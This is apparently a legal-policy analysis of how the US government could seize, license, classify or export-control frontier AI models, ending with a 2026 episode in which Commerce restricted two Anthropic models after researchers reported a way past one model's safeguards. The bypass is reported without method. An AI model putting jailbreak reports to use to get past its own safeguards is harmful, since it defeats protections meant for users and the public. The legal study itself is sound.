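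Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the seizure. They relied on his role as commander in chief, but Black held that this role did not extend to seizing private property to keep production going, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize strike-bound plants.

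Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which ties the President's power to what Congress has done. The President's authority is greatest when Congress has authorised the act. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on circumstances. Presidential authority is weakest when it is used against Congress's expressed or implied will, because the President can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit.

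Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest position because Congress had already legislated on seizure. The Selective Service Act of 1948, whose plant-seizure clause is now section 3816, required compulsory orders that Truman had not placed. Title II was also then in force, and the government admitted that it had not met its conditions, calling the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

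#### An order to hand over weights

If a President ordered Anthropic to deliver the weights of Mythos Preview to the Pentagon and cited only his powers as commander in chief, Anthropic would argue that the order repeated the steel mill seizure struck down in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Congress still has seizure laws, but the President has not met their conditions. It let an earlier law for requisitioning equipment expire. It has also given him supply powers under the Defense Production Act, but these leave the product with its owner.

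The government would argue that the seizure falls in the zone of twilight. It could say that Congress has never considered model weights, and that letting a power lapse in 1953 did not forbid its use in 2026. It could add that Congress had prescribed a procedure for the kind of labour dispute in which Truman intervened, but that no procedure exists for a model that can break into a power grid. Two justices in the majority left some room for this argument. Tom Clark thought that the President has independent power in a grave emergency if Congress has laid down no procedure for it. Harold Burton left open what the President could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack.

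Anthropic would probably win if the President wanted the model only as a better tool for future operations, because that is procurement, on which Congress has legislated heavily. The government's chances would improve if a foreign attack on American hospitals were under way and only this model could stop it. Even then, the government would have to explain why it needed the weights when it could order the company to run the model. The law firm Jones Walker thinks *Youngstown* also casts doubt on forcing a company to remove a model's safety controls, which would matter if the President ordered Anthropic to do more than hand over the existing weights.

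Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, thought Truman had acted properly to keep the steel mills open until Congress could decide. Truman had reported to Congress the next morning and promised to abide by its decision. That seizure could at least be reversed, and the companies got their mills back after 55 days. But a government that held a model's weights for that long could copy them as often as it liked. A judge could order it to delete the copies but would struggle to check that it had, and could not undo any operation the model had carried out.

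A company therefore needs a court order before the government copies the file, and *Youngstown* also supports granting one. The government had argued that the steel companies should wait and sue for money. The Court disagreed, partly because the damage from government control of a working business would be hard to measure. It also doubted that an owner could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure. Justice William Douglas thought only Congress could authorise a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for a lawful one.

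### What the government would owe

When the United States takes private property for public use (a "taking" in legal terms), the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation. To claim compensation for a model, a company must first show that the model is property.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why a claim to compensation for seized model weights depends on trade-secret law. A mathematical training process produces the weights, so they lack the human author that US copyright law requires. Patents can protect some specific AI inventions but not the general know-how behind a good model. Trade-secret law protects the weights as long as the company keeps them secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be private property under the Fifth Amendment.

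Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' products. The Court held that the agency would have to pay for this use if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy, because that promise gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation that the agency would keep the data to itself. Anthropic could make a similar argument about weights that it has never shown to anyone outside the company.

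Much of the later case law concerns disclosure to the public. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have forced tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients. One judge in the majority reasoned that publication destroys a trade secret completely. A government that copies weights and guards them well publishes nothing, and the company can go on selling API access. The government has still taken the company's ability to exclude others from its trade secret, but the financial loss may be modest.

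Some emergency takings require no compensation, and Musser lists this among several ways the state can avoid paying. The best-known example is *United States v. Caltex* (1952). The Army had blown up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court held that the owners could not claim for them, though the government had already paid for the oil stocks. By analogy, the government might owe nothing if it wiped a server to stop a foreign army from capturing a model's weights, but it would have to pay if it took the weights for its own use.

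#### A laundry and a coal mine

In 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The government offered rent for the building and machines. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the company could also claim compensation for its delivery routes, meaning the regular trade it had built up, if a buyer of the business would have paid for them. An owner who loses a site permanently can move and keep the customers, but the laundry was going to get its plant back, so it could not sensibly build another in the meantime.

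*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned the costs of running a seized business. The government took over the coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike. It left the managers in charge but made them act as its agents and fly the American flag at each mine. The Court treated this as a real taking and upheld an award of about $2,200 for extra wages that the government made Pewee pay. Four justices thought a government that takes over a business must bear all its operating losses. Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought it must bear only the losses it caused.

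Under *Pewee*, if officials take command of a model and company engineers keep working under them, the government cannot avoid paying compensation just because the model stays on its owner's machines.

#### An illustrative six-month taking

A hypothetical company earns $100 million a month from a cyber model that costs $60 million a month to run, which leaves $40 million. It expects the model to earn this for another 18 months, until newer models make it worthless. The government takes the model for the first six of those months.

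If the government seizes the servers and keeps everyone else off them, a fair rent might be the company's lost profit of $240 million. The government also pays the $360 million in running costs. If it leaves those to the company, *Pewee* supports a claim for them as well. By the time the servers are returned, a fifth of the customers have moved to a competitor. The model would have earned $480 million over its remaining 12 months, so losing those customers costs the company $96 million.

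If the government takes only a copy, the company keeps its business and customers, so the rent is closer to the price of a government licence, say $10 million a month.

In either case, the weights might leak from a government computer at the end of the six months. Suppose cheap copies then halve the company's remaining profit.

| | Government takes the servers | Government takes a copy |
|---|---|---|
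| Rent for six months | $240 million | $60 million |
| Customers who do not return | $96 million | None |
| Total if the weights stay secret | $336 million | $60 million |
| Lost secrecy if the weights leak | $192 million | $240 million |
| Total if the weights leak | $528 million | $300 million |

The company could recover the rent most easily, although the two sides would argue about the figure because there is no market in six-month rentals of frontier models. It would rely on *Kimball* to claim for the lost customers. The government would answer that households stayed with a laundry for years, while a software company can switch to another model in an afternoon, so nobody would pay much for a list of API customers.

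Lost secrecy is the largest item in the copying case and the hardest to prove. The company would have to show that the leak came from the government and not from its own staff. If foreign spies had stolen the government's copy, the government would argue that theft by someone else is not a taking for public use. The company would also have trouble verifying that the government had deleted its copy after six months. If the copy still existed, the taking would be continuing and the government would still owe rent.

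Courts measure compensation by the owner's loss, so none of these sums depends on what the model did for the state. The company would receive the same amount even if the seized model found a way into an enemy's missile system.

Under section 706, the President sets the amount of compensation. An owner who rejects that amount gets 75% of it at once and must sue for the rest, according to the U.S. Code. A large company can afford to wait, but a smaller one that had lost its only product for six months might run out of money before the case ended.

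### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence is state permission to use protected intellectual property without the owner's consent, for payment. In practice it helps a government very little in getting a model, though it seems milder than requisition because nothing is seized.

In the United States, under section 1498 of Title 28, if the government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation, uses a patented invention without a licence, the patent owner can sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an order to stop the use. The section has a similar rule for copyright. Britain's equivalent is Crown use. Under the Patents Act 1977, a government department can use a patented invention for the services of the Crown, or authorise somebody else in writing to do so. The department must pay the owner on terms that they agree or a court sets. The permitted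 uses widen in a declared emergency.

Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization, whose agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, limits compulsory licences. Under Article 31, which covers patents, a government normally has to try to negotiate with the owner first, but it can skip this in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence must be non-exclusive, and the owner must receive adequate remuneration. Article 39 requires members to protect trade secrets and provides no licensing procedure for them. Article 73 lets members take action they consider necessary for their essential security in war or another emergency in international relations. A state that seized model weights in wartime could rely on Article 73, but it would also need a power in its own law to seize them.

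The newest scheme is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), in force since January 2026. It lets the European Commission grant a licence valid across the Union. The Union must first have declared a crisis under one of three existing laws, two on public health and one on emergencies in the internal market. The Commission must also conclude that the protected invention is needed to supply crisis-relevant products, and that voluntary agreements and other means would not secure them in time. The owner can comment before the decision and receives payment, and the licence ends when the crisis does.

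A cyberattack that stopped goods from moving between member states might qualify as an internal-market emergency, and the Commission could then use the EU's compulsory licensing regulation to license a patented method for repairing the affected software. It could not use the regulation to obtain an offensive model that counts as a defence-related product, because the regulation excludes such products. The regulation covers patents and closely related rights, and does not require anyone to disclose trade secrets.

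ECTA (2025), a European association of trade mark practitioners, asks whether a licensee could avoid this last limit. A patent is sometimes useless without the know-how to apply it, and Article 13 requires the owner not to undermine the licensing process, so a licensee might argue that withholding the know-how is a breach. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because Article 2 rules out any obligation to disclose trade secrets under the regulation.

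None of these licences would give a government the model's weights. They remove a legal obstacle for someone who is already able to use the invention. A patent has to describe its invention publicly, so a licensed manufacturer can read the description and start work. A government with a licence for Anthropic's patents could use the training methods they describe, but it would still need the data, the chips and many months to train its own model. A copyright licence would not make the company hand over the weights either, and in the United States copyright may not protect them.

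Compulsory licences become useful once the state has the weights. A government may have downloaded an open model whose terms forbid military use, or seized a closed one that relies on other companies' patented techniques. Section 1498 would then let it keep using the model and pay any patent or copyright owner with a valid claim. The navy was in this position in 1917, when it already had the radio stations and patents were the only remaining obstacle.

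## Classification and secrecy orders

Sometimes a government does not need a model itself and only wants to restrict what people disclose about it. US law has a general system for classifying information, special rules for nuclear secrets, and a power to order secrecy for inventions when someone applies to patent them. Very little of this applies to a model that a private company has trained with its own money.

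### What officials can classify

Most US classification follows the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official classifying information must hold classification authority, either directly from the President or by delegation, and must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include system vulnerabilities and technological matters relating to national security. The government must also own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced.

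Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Most classifications last ten years, and officials can extend them to 25.

A report that a model can hack into power stations would easily meet the category and damage tests for classification. But it would fail the ownership test if a private company had trained and tested the model for its own purposes. An executive order directs the President's officials, and no statute lets them make private AI research secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to grant that power explicitly.

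"Control" means the authority of the agency that originated the information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. The Commerce Department could not establish control over a company's model by banning its export, because the department did not originate the model.

#### When a private model could qualify

Government funding is the simplest route to classifying a model. If the Pentagon pays a company to train a cyber model, the company produces that model for the government, and officials can classify it. Buying access to a model already on sale does not give them that power. If the Pentagon pays for a specially tuned version of a commercial model, officials could probably classify the tuned weights but not the original.

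A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The literal wording of this rule could cover a company that only sells chatbot subscriptions to the Pentagon. But the agency would still have to apply the ownership test, so the company's private research should be safe from classification.

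Training on classified data is riskier for the company. Anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information has to carry its markings over to the new document. Weights may not count as such a document, but models memorise some of their training data, and users can sometimes extract it. Since nobody can reliably identify which weights encode a secret, a cautious official would mark the whole file as classified. A company would therefore be wise to train only a separate copy of the model on classified data.

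An agency that runs a commercial model on its own classified network can classify its prompts, the model's answers and the logs. The company still owns the weights, and a licence to run them does not make them government information. If the government requisitioned the weights outright, it would own them and could classify them, but it would also have to stop the company from using the original freely, and would owe much more compensation than for a copy alone.

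The order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, and tells them not to classify when they have significant doubt. A company cannot enforce the rule on doubt in court. Officials have more freedom with the government's own tests. They keep the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 secret, and the White House will not disclose its evaluation framework for AI models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

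### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act applies to "restricted data" regardless of who owns it. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because nobody has to classify it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule applies equally to a government laboratory and to a student working alone. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and by their account the government classified his work.

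It is a crime to communicate restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe someone will use it to injure the country. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI models. A model's weights might be restricted data if they are published and anyone can extract bomb designs from them, but perhaps only the model's answers would be if it is closed and filters can block such answers. The ATOMIC Act, a bill from August 2026, would have national laboratories test the largest models for nuclear-related risks (Deseret News, 2026). None of this helps a government worried about hacking, because information on how to break into a bank's network is not data about atomic weapons.

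### United States v. Progressive

Only one court has ruled directly on the born-secret doctrine, in 1979. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out from unclassified material how a hydrogen bomb functions. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish the result as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It".

The government sued to stop publication. It conceded that much of the science was already public but argued that Morland had combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. In March Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that free speech could not extend to information that might endanger life itself. As Zhang and Henderson point out, he also seems to have inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" in harm from the danger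 of the information, without asking much about what the editors intended.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* published a letter from an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that disclosed much the same ideas. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

#### Prior restraint after the case

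Warren's injunction was a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it occurs. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher treat those words as the test for any ban on publishing AI research.

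Because the *Progressive* case ended without an appeal ruling, Warren's decision binds no other court. It is unsettled whether Congress can forbid people to publish what they have worked out from public sources, or whether the threat of a cyberattack could ever be grave enough to justify blocking publication. In *Progressive*, the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction. The government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case, and it would have none against an AI company that wanted to publish a hacking method.

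Courts may treat research papers and model weights differently. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than from publishing a paper on how it trained one. Even if weights count as speech, a licensing scheme could still be constitutional if it set clear standards, required prompt decisions, made officials justify each refusal and gave applicants access to a court.

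### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to suppress a wholly private invention. It works through the patent system because a patent application has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) sets out the procedure, which would apply to a company that tried to patent a method of training models to exploit software flaws.

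Screeners at the Patent Office would check the application against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is secret, but the one from 1971 includes inflatable boats and solar generators. If the method matched an entry, the Office would send the application to a defence agency. If the agency found that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Office would order the company to keep the method secret and withhold the patent.

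The order would last for up to a year, and the agency could renew it annually without limit. Under the U.S. Code, an order in force during a war does not lapse while the war continues. The company could petition the Office to lift the order and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, though it might never learn why officials had picked its application. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest orders forbid export but allow other disclosure for business purposes, and the strictest require the owner to treat the application as classified.

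A company that wilfully disclosed the method could lose its patent rights and its claim to compensation. The people responsible would risk a fine and up to two years in prison.

The company could not claim compensation from the agency until the Office had found the application fit for a patent. If the agency refused, the company could sue. Alternatively, it could wait to sue until the government had lifted the order and the patent had issued. A congressional committee found in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". That right would be worth even less for an AI training method, which might be obsolete before the examiner finished.

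Constitutional challenges are just as hard to bring. In *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015), the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles argued that a secrecy order had violated their right to free speech. The court would not hear the argument, because the government had already lifted the order and the injury was in the past. An inventor who sues while an order is still in force may have to reveal secrets to prove the case, and the government can ask the court to dismiss it for that reason.

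According to the video *Your patent sucks*, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal year 2025, and officials imposed 18 new ones on private inventors that year. Most orders cover the work of government employees and contractors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports that new orders rose from 125 in fiscal 2023 to 356 in fiscal 2024, mainly at the request of the Navy and Air Force. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, used such orders against cryptographers in the 1970s but sponsored only two between fiscal 2020 and 2024.

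An AI company can avoid a patent secrecy order by not applying for a patent, because the Patent Office can act only on an application. Companies already protect their weights as trade secrets, so they lose little by not filing. If a company did apply, its application would describe a method, and the order would not cover the weights of a model already in service. US law also lets inventors publish up to a year before they file, so rivals may have read about the invention before an order is issued.

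### A lab finds that its model can break a widely used system

Suppose a US company tests a new model at its own expense and concludes that the model can defeat a remote-login system used by banks and government departments. The company records this conclusion in an internal report, along with working attack code, and shows the report to the NSA.

| Item | Could officials classify it? | Who would decide? |
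|---|---|---|
| The company's report and attack code | No, because the company did the work for itself | Nobody |
| The model's weights | No, for the same reason | Nobody |
| The NSA's finding that the attack also works on military networks | Yes | An NSA official with classification authority |
| A list of the departments at risk, compiled by the NSA | Yes, even if each entry is public, provided the list reveals something new | The same official |
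| Further tests that the NSA pays the company to run | Yes | The NSA, with the company applying the markings |

Only people with a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know may see the classified items. The engineers who wrote the report would probably lack the clearance. They could still discuss their own findings, subject to their employer's rules, but could not join the NSA's follow-up tests. If the NSA told a cleared executive that the flaw was much worse than the report suggested, the executive could not tell the engineers why fixing it had become urgent.

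Foreign researchers would have more difficulty getting clearance, because the government normally clears only US citizens, with rare, limited exceptions. The company would have to split its team by nationality for the commissioned work. Classification would not keep a foreign researcher away from the original report, so the government would need to use export law for that.

In a similar case in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The companies had not broken encryption, but the Trump administration asked them to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did. Classification law probably allowed the government to do no more than ask, unless it had paid for the research.

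### Should dangerous capabilities be born secret?

Congress could close this gap by extending the nuclear rule to AI. The argument for this is that some models can do damage on the scale of a weapon, private companies now develop these capabilities before the state does, and secrecy from the moment of creation would keep the capabilities from enemies. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared frontier models to digital nuclear weapons in June 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе*. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such analogies are steering AI policy off course.

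The premise about damage is stronger than it was in September 2025, when Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. AISI's Zero Energy results have since made that claim harder to maintain. But a software flaw becomes harmless once everyone has installed the fix, while a bomb design works indefinitely. That favours secrecy for weeks or months, whereas the Atomic Energy Act sets no time limit.

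Secrecy is also unlikely to work. Morland and Phillips both got their results from public material, and Zhang and Henderson wonder whether information controls are the right tool. The need for plutonium or enriched uranium reinforced nuclear secrecy, but an attacker who has a model's weights needs only computers. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Even perfect secrecy would help only for the few months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones.

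A born-secret rule also depends on people being able to recognise the secret when they create it. A physicist who designs a warhead knows what the drawing is for, but Anthropic learned how well Mythos Preview could write exploits only by testing it. The law would therefore have to define the secret by a test score, and companies would need to know the threshold, which the government currently keeps classified for cyber capability.

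The worst problem with secrecy is that it would hinder defenders. The people who maintain a login system need to know how a model broke it, and many of them work abroad without clearances, whereas nobody needs a warhead design to protect a city. Congress could let companies tell maintainers about flaws and limit secrecy to weights and working attack code, for a few months at a time, with quick access to a judge. That law would be much easier to defend in court, though apart from its name it would have little in common with the nuclear secrecy rule.

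## Export controls as an order to stop

Export law gives the US government more power over a private company's model than secrecy law does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers worldwide.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, some of them by the US government and AISI. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign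 military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

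Lutnick had not forbidden Americans in the United States to use the models. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

Talks began almost immediately. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had considered the "diversion risks" and was satisfied with the safeguards for some users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the order. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners.

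Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

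Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A licensing system provides such approval, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models.

### The dispute over the risk

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the administration's account, given on 13 June by David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model,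 and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. He argued that anything that let people operate a cyber weapon had to be serious, and noted that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. He denied that the control was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

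Anthropic said that officials had described their evidence only verbally. In its view, the bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor, known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. It argued that if such a bypass justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models, including one from China's Moonshot AI, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

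These accounts could both be true. Amodei may have refused to withdraw the model because he thought the evidence was thin. In its two statements on the episode, Anthropic did not say whether officials had made the request Sacks described.

The disagreement is about when a capability justifies control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, the government asks how much a model adds to the capabilities an adversary can already get elsewhere. The government could instead use a capability test and act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic relied on the incremental-risk test. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability test, because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread.

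Anthropic has the better argument about the reported bypass. If weaker models produce the same results, shutting down Fable 5 did not keep attackers from getting what Amazon's researchers obtained. The government's concern makes more sense if it was about what else might get through the safeguards. One gap gave officials some reason to expect others, and the safeguards restricted access to the strongest hacking model then available.

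The risk that outsiders might gain access would be a better explanation than the bypass for why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need a bypass. In April, unauthorised people had used information from a data breach to access an earlier restricted version. The news site Semafor also reported, citing one source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised the suspected access in their talks about the bypass.

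On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the restrictions. Their objections are credible on the bypass, which they were well qualified to judge, and on the harm to defenders, but less so on foreign espionage, because they presumably had not seen whatever intelligence the government held.

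### How an export letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, each with a classification number that exporters use to check whether a given destination needs a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration added number 4E091 for the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, so no entry on the list clearly covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

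BIS can impose a licence requirement without relying on the list by sending an is-informed letter. It privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a given export, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the method is not new but calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

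The letter applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Section 734.13(b) of the regulations treats "any release in the United States of 'technology' or source code" to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A company that gives controlled technology to a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa has exported it to France.

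Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

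A worldwide order fits awkwardly with a rule about named countries. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying that finding to every foreign person. Commerce's best answer is that people who use a model over a network can hide who and where they are, so Russian military intelligence could pose as a Belgian start-up. This is a fair point about AI services, but it would also justify worldwide licensing of almost any sensitive software offered online.

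#### The missing interagency review

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

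S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. That may be a sufficient answer for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not answer the House members' question about how Commerce identifies an emerging technology. If Commerce skipped a step that section 4817 requires, it would have to defend the order on the military-intelligence rule alone.

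When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler also said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. He said such evaluations are the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce needs to explain why the earlier version justified a worldwide order.

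### What might count as the export

Even a properly issued letter can only require a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer. Whether Anthropic was exporting anything depends on whether the controlled item is the model's weights, its outputs or its use over a network.

#### Weights

Export law fits model weights best. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the technology item itself. If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 to a company in Germany, few lawyers would doubt that this was an export.

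There is still some room for argument. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify one. Anthropic could also argue that weights are like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed-export rule excludes. If a court agreed, a foreign employee could handle the weights inside the United States without a licence, though sending them abroad might still need one.

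A control on weights would have affected Anthropic's staff, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the problem, but not its customers, who never receive the weights. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that the order locked out most of the labs' engineers. The 70% figure does not establish this, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

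#### Outputs

A company clearly releases a model's answer when it reaches the customer, but it is less clear whether the answer contains controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it can, because the law classifies information by its purpose, regardless of who or what wrote it. Working attack code might qualify if it were necessary to develop or use hacking software that the regulations already cover.

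The Law Reform Institute tested a similar idea on military technology. Working with an expert in arms-export rules, it asked models from four US developers straightforward questions, without trying to get round their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that the expert thought the rules would probably control. Nobody built the items to check that the answers were right, so the test is better evidence of legal exposure than of danger.

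The company that runs a model is the most likely exporter of the model's answers, because it decides who gets access and what the filters block. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company might be liable even when a user has tricked the model. It also could not easily claim that the answers were already public, because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and it sends the result to only one person.

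This theory supports a much narrower order than Lutnick's. Most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with hacking, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Rozenshtein explains that to justify a ban on all foreign use on the basis of dangerous outputs, Commerce has to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest. Whether they could depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

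#### API access

The order's effect on customers depended on treating API access as an export, which is the weakest of the three theories. The deemed-export rule requires a "release", and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to AI, since a customer never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

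Commerce had also taken this position on cloud software for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control so long as the customer received neither technology nor source code. Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. An agency may change its position, but a private letter threatening one company with prosecution is a poor way to announce the change to an industry that has built its products on the old one.

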